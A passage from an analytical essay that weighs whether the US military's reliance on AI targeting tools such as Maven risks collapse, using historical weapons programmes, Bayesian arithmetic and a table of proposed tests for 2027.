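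Losing Maven would thus have slowed that war considerably without ending it. The slowdown might not have changed the outcome, since Steckler finds that the bombing struggled to produce good strategic results. But processing 100 targets a day instead of 5,000 might well decide a war against an invasion fleet that could cross a strait within days. In 1991 the coalition against Iraq flew more than 100,000 sorties in about six weeks without anything like Maven, but it had large planning staffs that today's forces have partly given up.

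Steckler's study is mainly about drones, and he acknowledges that software is simpler to build and spread. Two million people used GenAI.mil in one week, which shows how fast software can spread, although few of them would be helpless without it. Steckler also expects a total war to remove many of the political, bureaucratic and cultural barriers to adoption. If so, dependence would grow fastest when armed forces had the least time for testing. He regards slow adoption as mostly a problem, and it may be one for a country that wants to keep its military lead, but it also means that the American military can still do most of its work without AI.

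### Do forces correct or withdraw what fails?

Soldiers in the field often drop a bad system quickly. One Ukrainian soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based update because he wasn't sure about using it in combat. Ukrainian forces stopped flying Altius after about a year, and the Pentagon reportedly paused L3Harris's contract after the boat accidents.

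Institutions are slower. The Navy ordered the Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, under an urgent contract in 2012, and the helicopter flew a year later. The Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, grounded the fleet for months after accidents in 2020, and decided in 2024 to get rid of it. Nothing in Steckler's account suggests that AI caused the accidents, but the Fire Scout's history shows that the Navy can withdraw an uncrewed system that disappoints it.

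The Army's experience with the Shadow, a reconnaissance drone, is less encouraging. From 2014 the Army paired it with Apache attack helicopters, although the Shadow was slow to launch and couldn't fly in wind and rain that the Apaches could handle. Steckler served in a squadron that used the pairing, and the Army named that squadron its top aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its commitment to the idea. Officers had little reason to report failure. The Army published papers praising the pairing in 2024, months after announcing that it would end the programme, and the programme stopped in 2025.

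The official programme lasted 11 years, but long before it ended, some units had stopped taking their Shadows on deployment because they had better reconnaissance aircraft. The Army's ability to fight depends more on what soldiers do than on its official records.

Users can quietly withdraw in this way only if they have an alternative and can see that the system is failing. The crews with the Shadow had an alternative, but the operators of the boats on Starlink apparently did not. Failure is also much harder to see when the system picks a wrong target than when a drone crashes.

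Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office make hidden failures more likely. Steckler puts the cuts at nearly 74% of the staff and 80% of the budget, while other accounts say about half of the staff, perhaps because they count contractors differently. Even so, the claim that forces won't react in time is false as a general rule. It is most plausible for software that fails silently and has no substitute.

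### Does continued use show that the systems are sound?

Defenders of military AI sometimes make the opposite mistake of treating a system's wide use as proof that it works. They argue that Maven has more than 100,000 users and that the Marine Corps would not have opened it to all its commands if it were unreliable.

History gives many reasons to doubt that fragility means collapse is near. American Marines in Vietnam had to rely on early M-16 rifles that often failed. Steckler notes that the United States rushed the B-29 bomber into production in the Second World War and lost more B-29s to engine problems than to enemy fire. The United States still used the bomber until the end of the war, and won. The B-29 is a good counterexample both to the idea that militaries won't use unreliable weapons and to the idea that forces that rely on them will collapse.

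Politics can also keep a system in service. The Air Force tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk, a large reconnaissance drone, but congressional committees repeatedly blocked its attempts. Both parties have lobbied for the troubled Littoral Combat Ship because it provides thousands of manufacturing jobs.

Continued use proves little about whether a system is sound. Suppose that 95% of sound systems and 60% of unsound ones are still in service after five years, and that an observer initially gives a system a 50% chance of being sound. If it is still in service after five years, that probability rises only to about 61%. If its owner has withdrawn it, the probability falls to about 11%. These percentages are invented, but withdrawal will be more informative than continued use whenever armed forces keep many unsound systems.

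Continued use is better evidence that a tool helps when its users have a choice. A pilot who could fly without a guidance module but pays for one out of his unit's budget probably believes that it helps. An office worker's use of a chatbot is much weaker evidence if he opens it because his department is counting users.

### What would count for or against the prediction

A claim that collapse is near is testable only if both sides agree in advance on a deadline and a threshold. The end of 2027 seems a reasonable deadline for "near". The thresholds in the table are proposals, and others might prefer stricter ones.

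| By | Would support the prediction | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 | In an exercise without Maven, a headquarters handles less than 10% of its usual number of targets | It handles more than half |
| 30 June 2027 | Inspectors who sample target records find serious errors in more than one in 20 | They find them in fewer than one in 200 |
| 31 December 2027 | A force shuts down a whole class of AI systems for 30 days and has no substitute | Shutdowns last less than a day, or other systems take over |
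| 31 December 2027 | An AI failure stops most units of a service from doing one of their main tasks for a week during a war | No such failure occurs in a force under heavy attack |

Only the last row describes a collapse. The other rows are tests for the dependence, hidden errors and lack of fallbacks that would make one possible. A drifting boat, a failed puzzle or a cancelled contract should not count as evidence that collapse is near. A cancelled contract would even be mild evidence that the force can correct its mistakes.

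Outsiders won't see most of these results. The Pentagon may never publish an exercise without Maven, and the lack of a published result shouldn't count as evidence for either side of the debate. A real collapse would be harder to hide, since journalists would notice if a country at war stopped launching strikes for a week without a ceasefire. Ukraine is probably the best place to look, because both armies there use AI under heavy jamming every day. A year without a reported collapse in the American military would show much less if the United States fought no capable enemy in that time.

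The more confident a prediction of collapse was, the more a 2027 without one should count against it. Suppose an observer is evenly split between the view that collapse is near, with a 60% chance of happening by the deadline, and the view that it is remote, with a 2% chance. If the deadline passes without a collapse, he should lower his confidence in the first view from 50% to about 29%. If the chance under the first view had been 95%, he should lower his confidence to about 5%.
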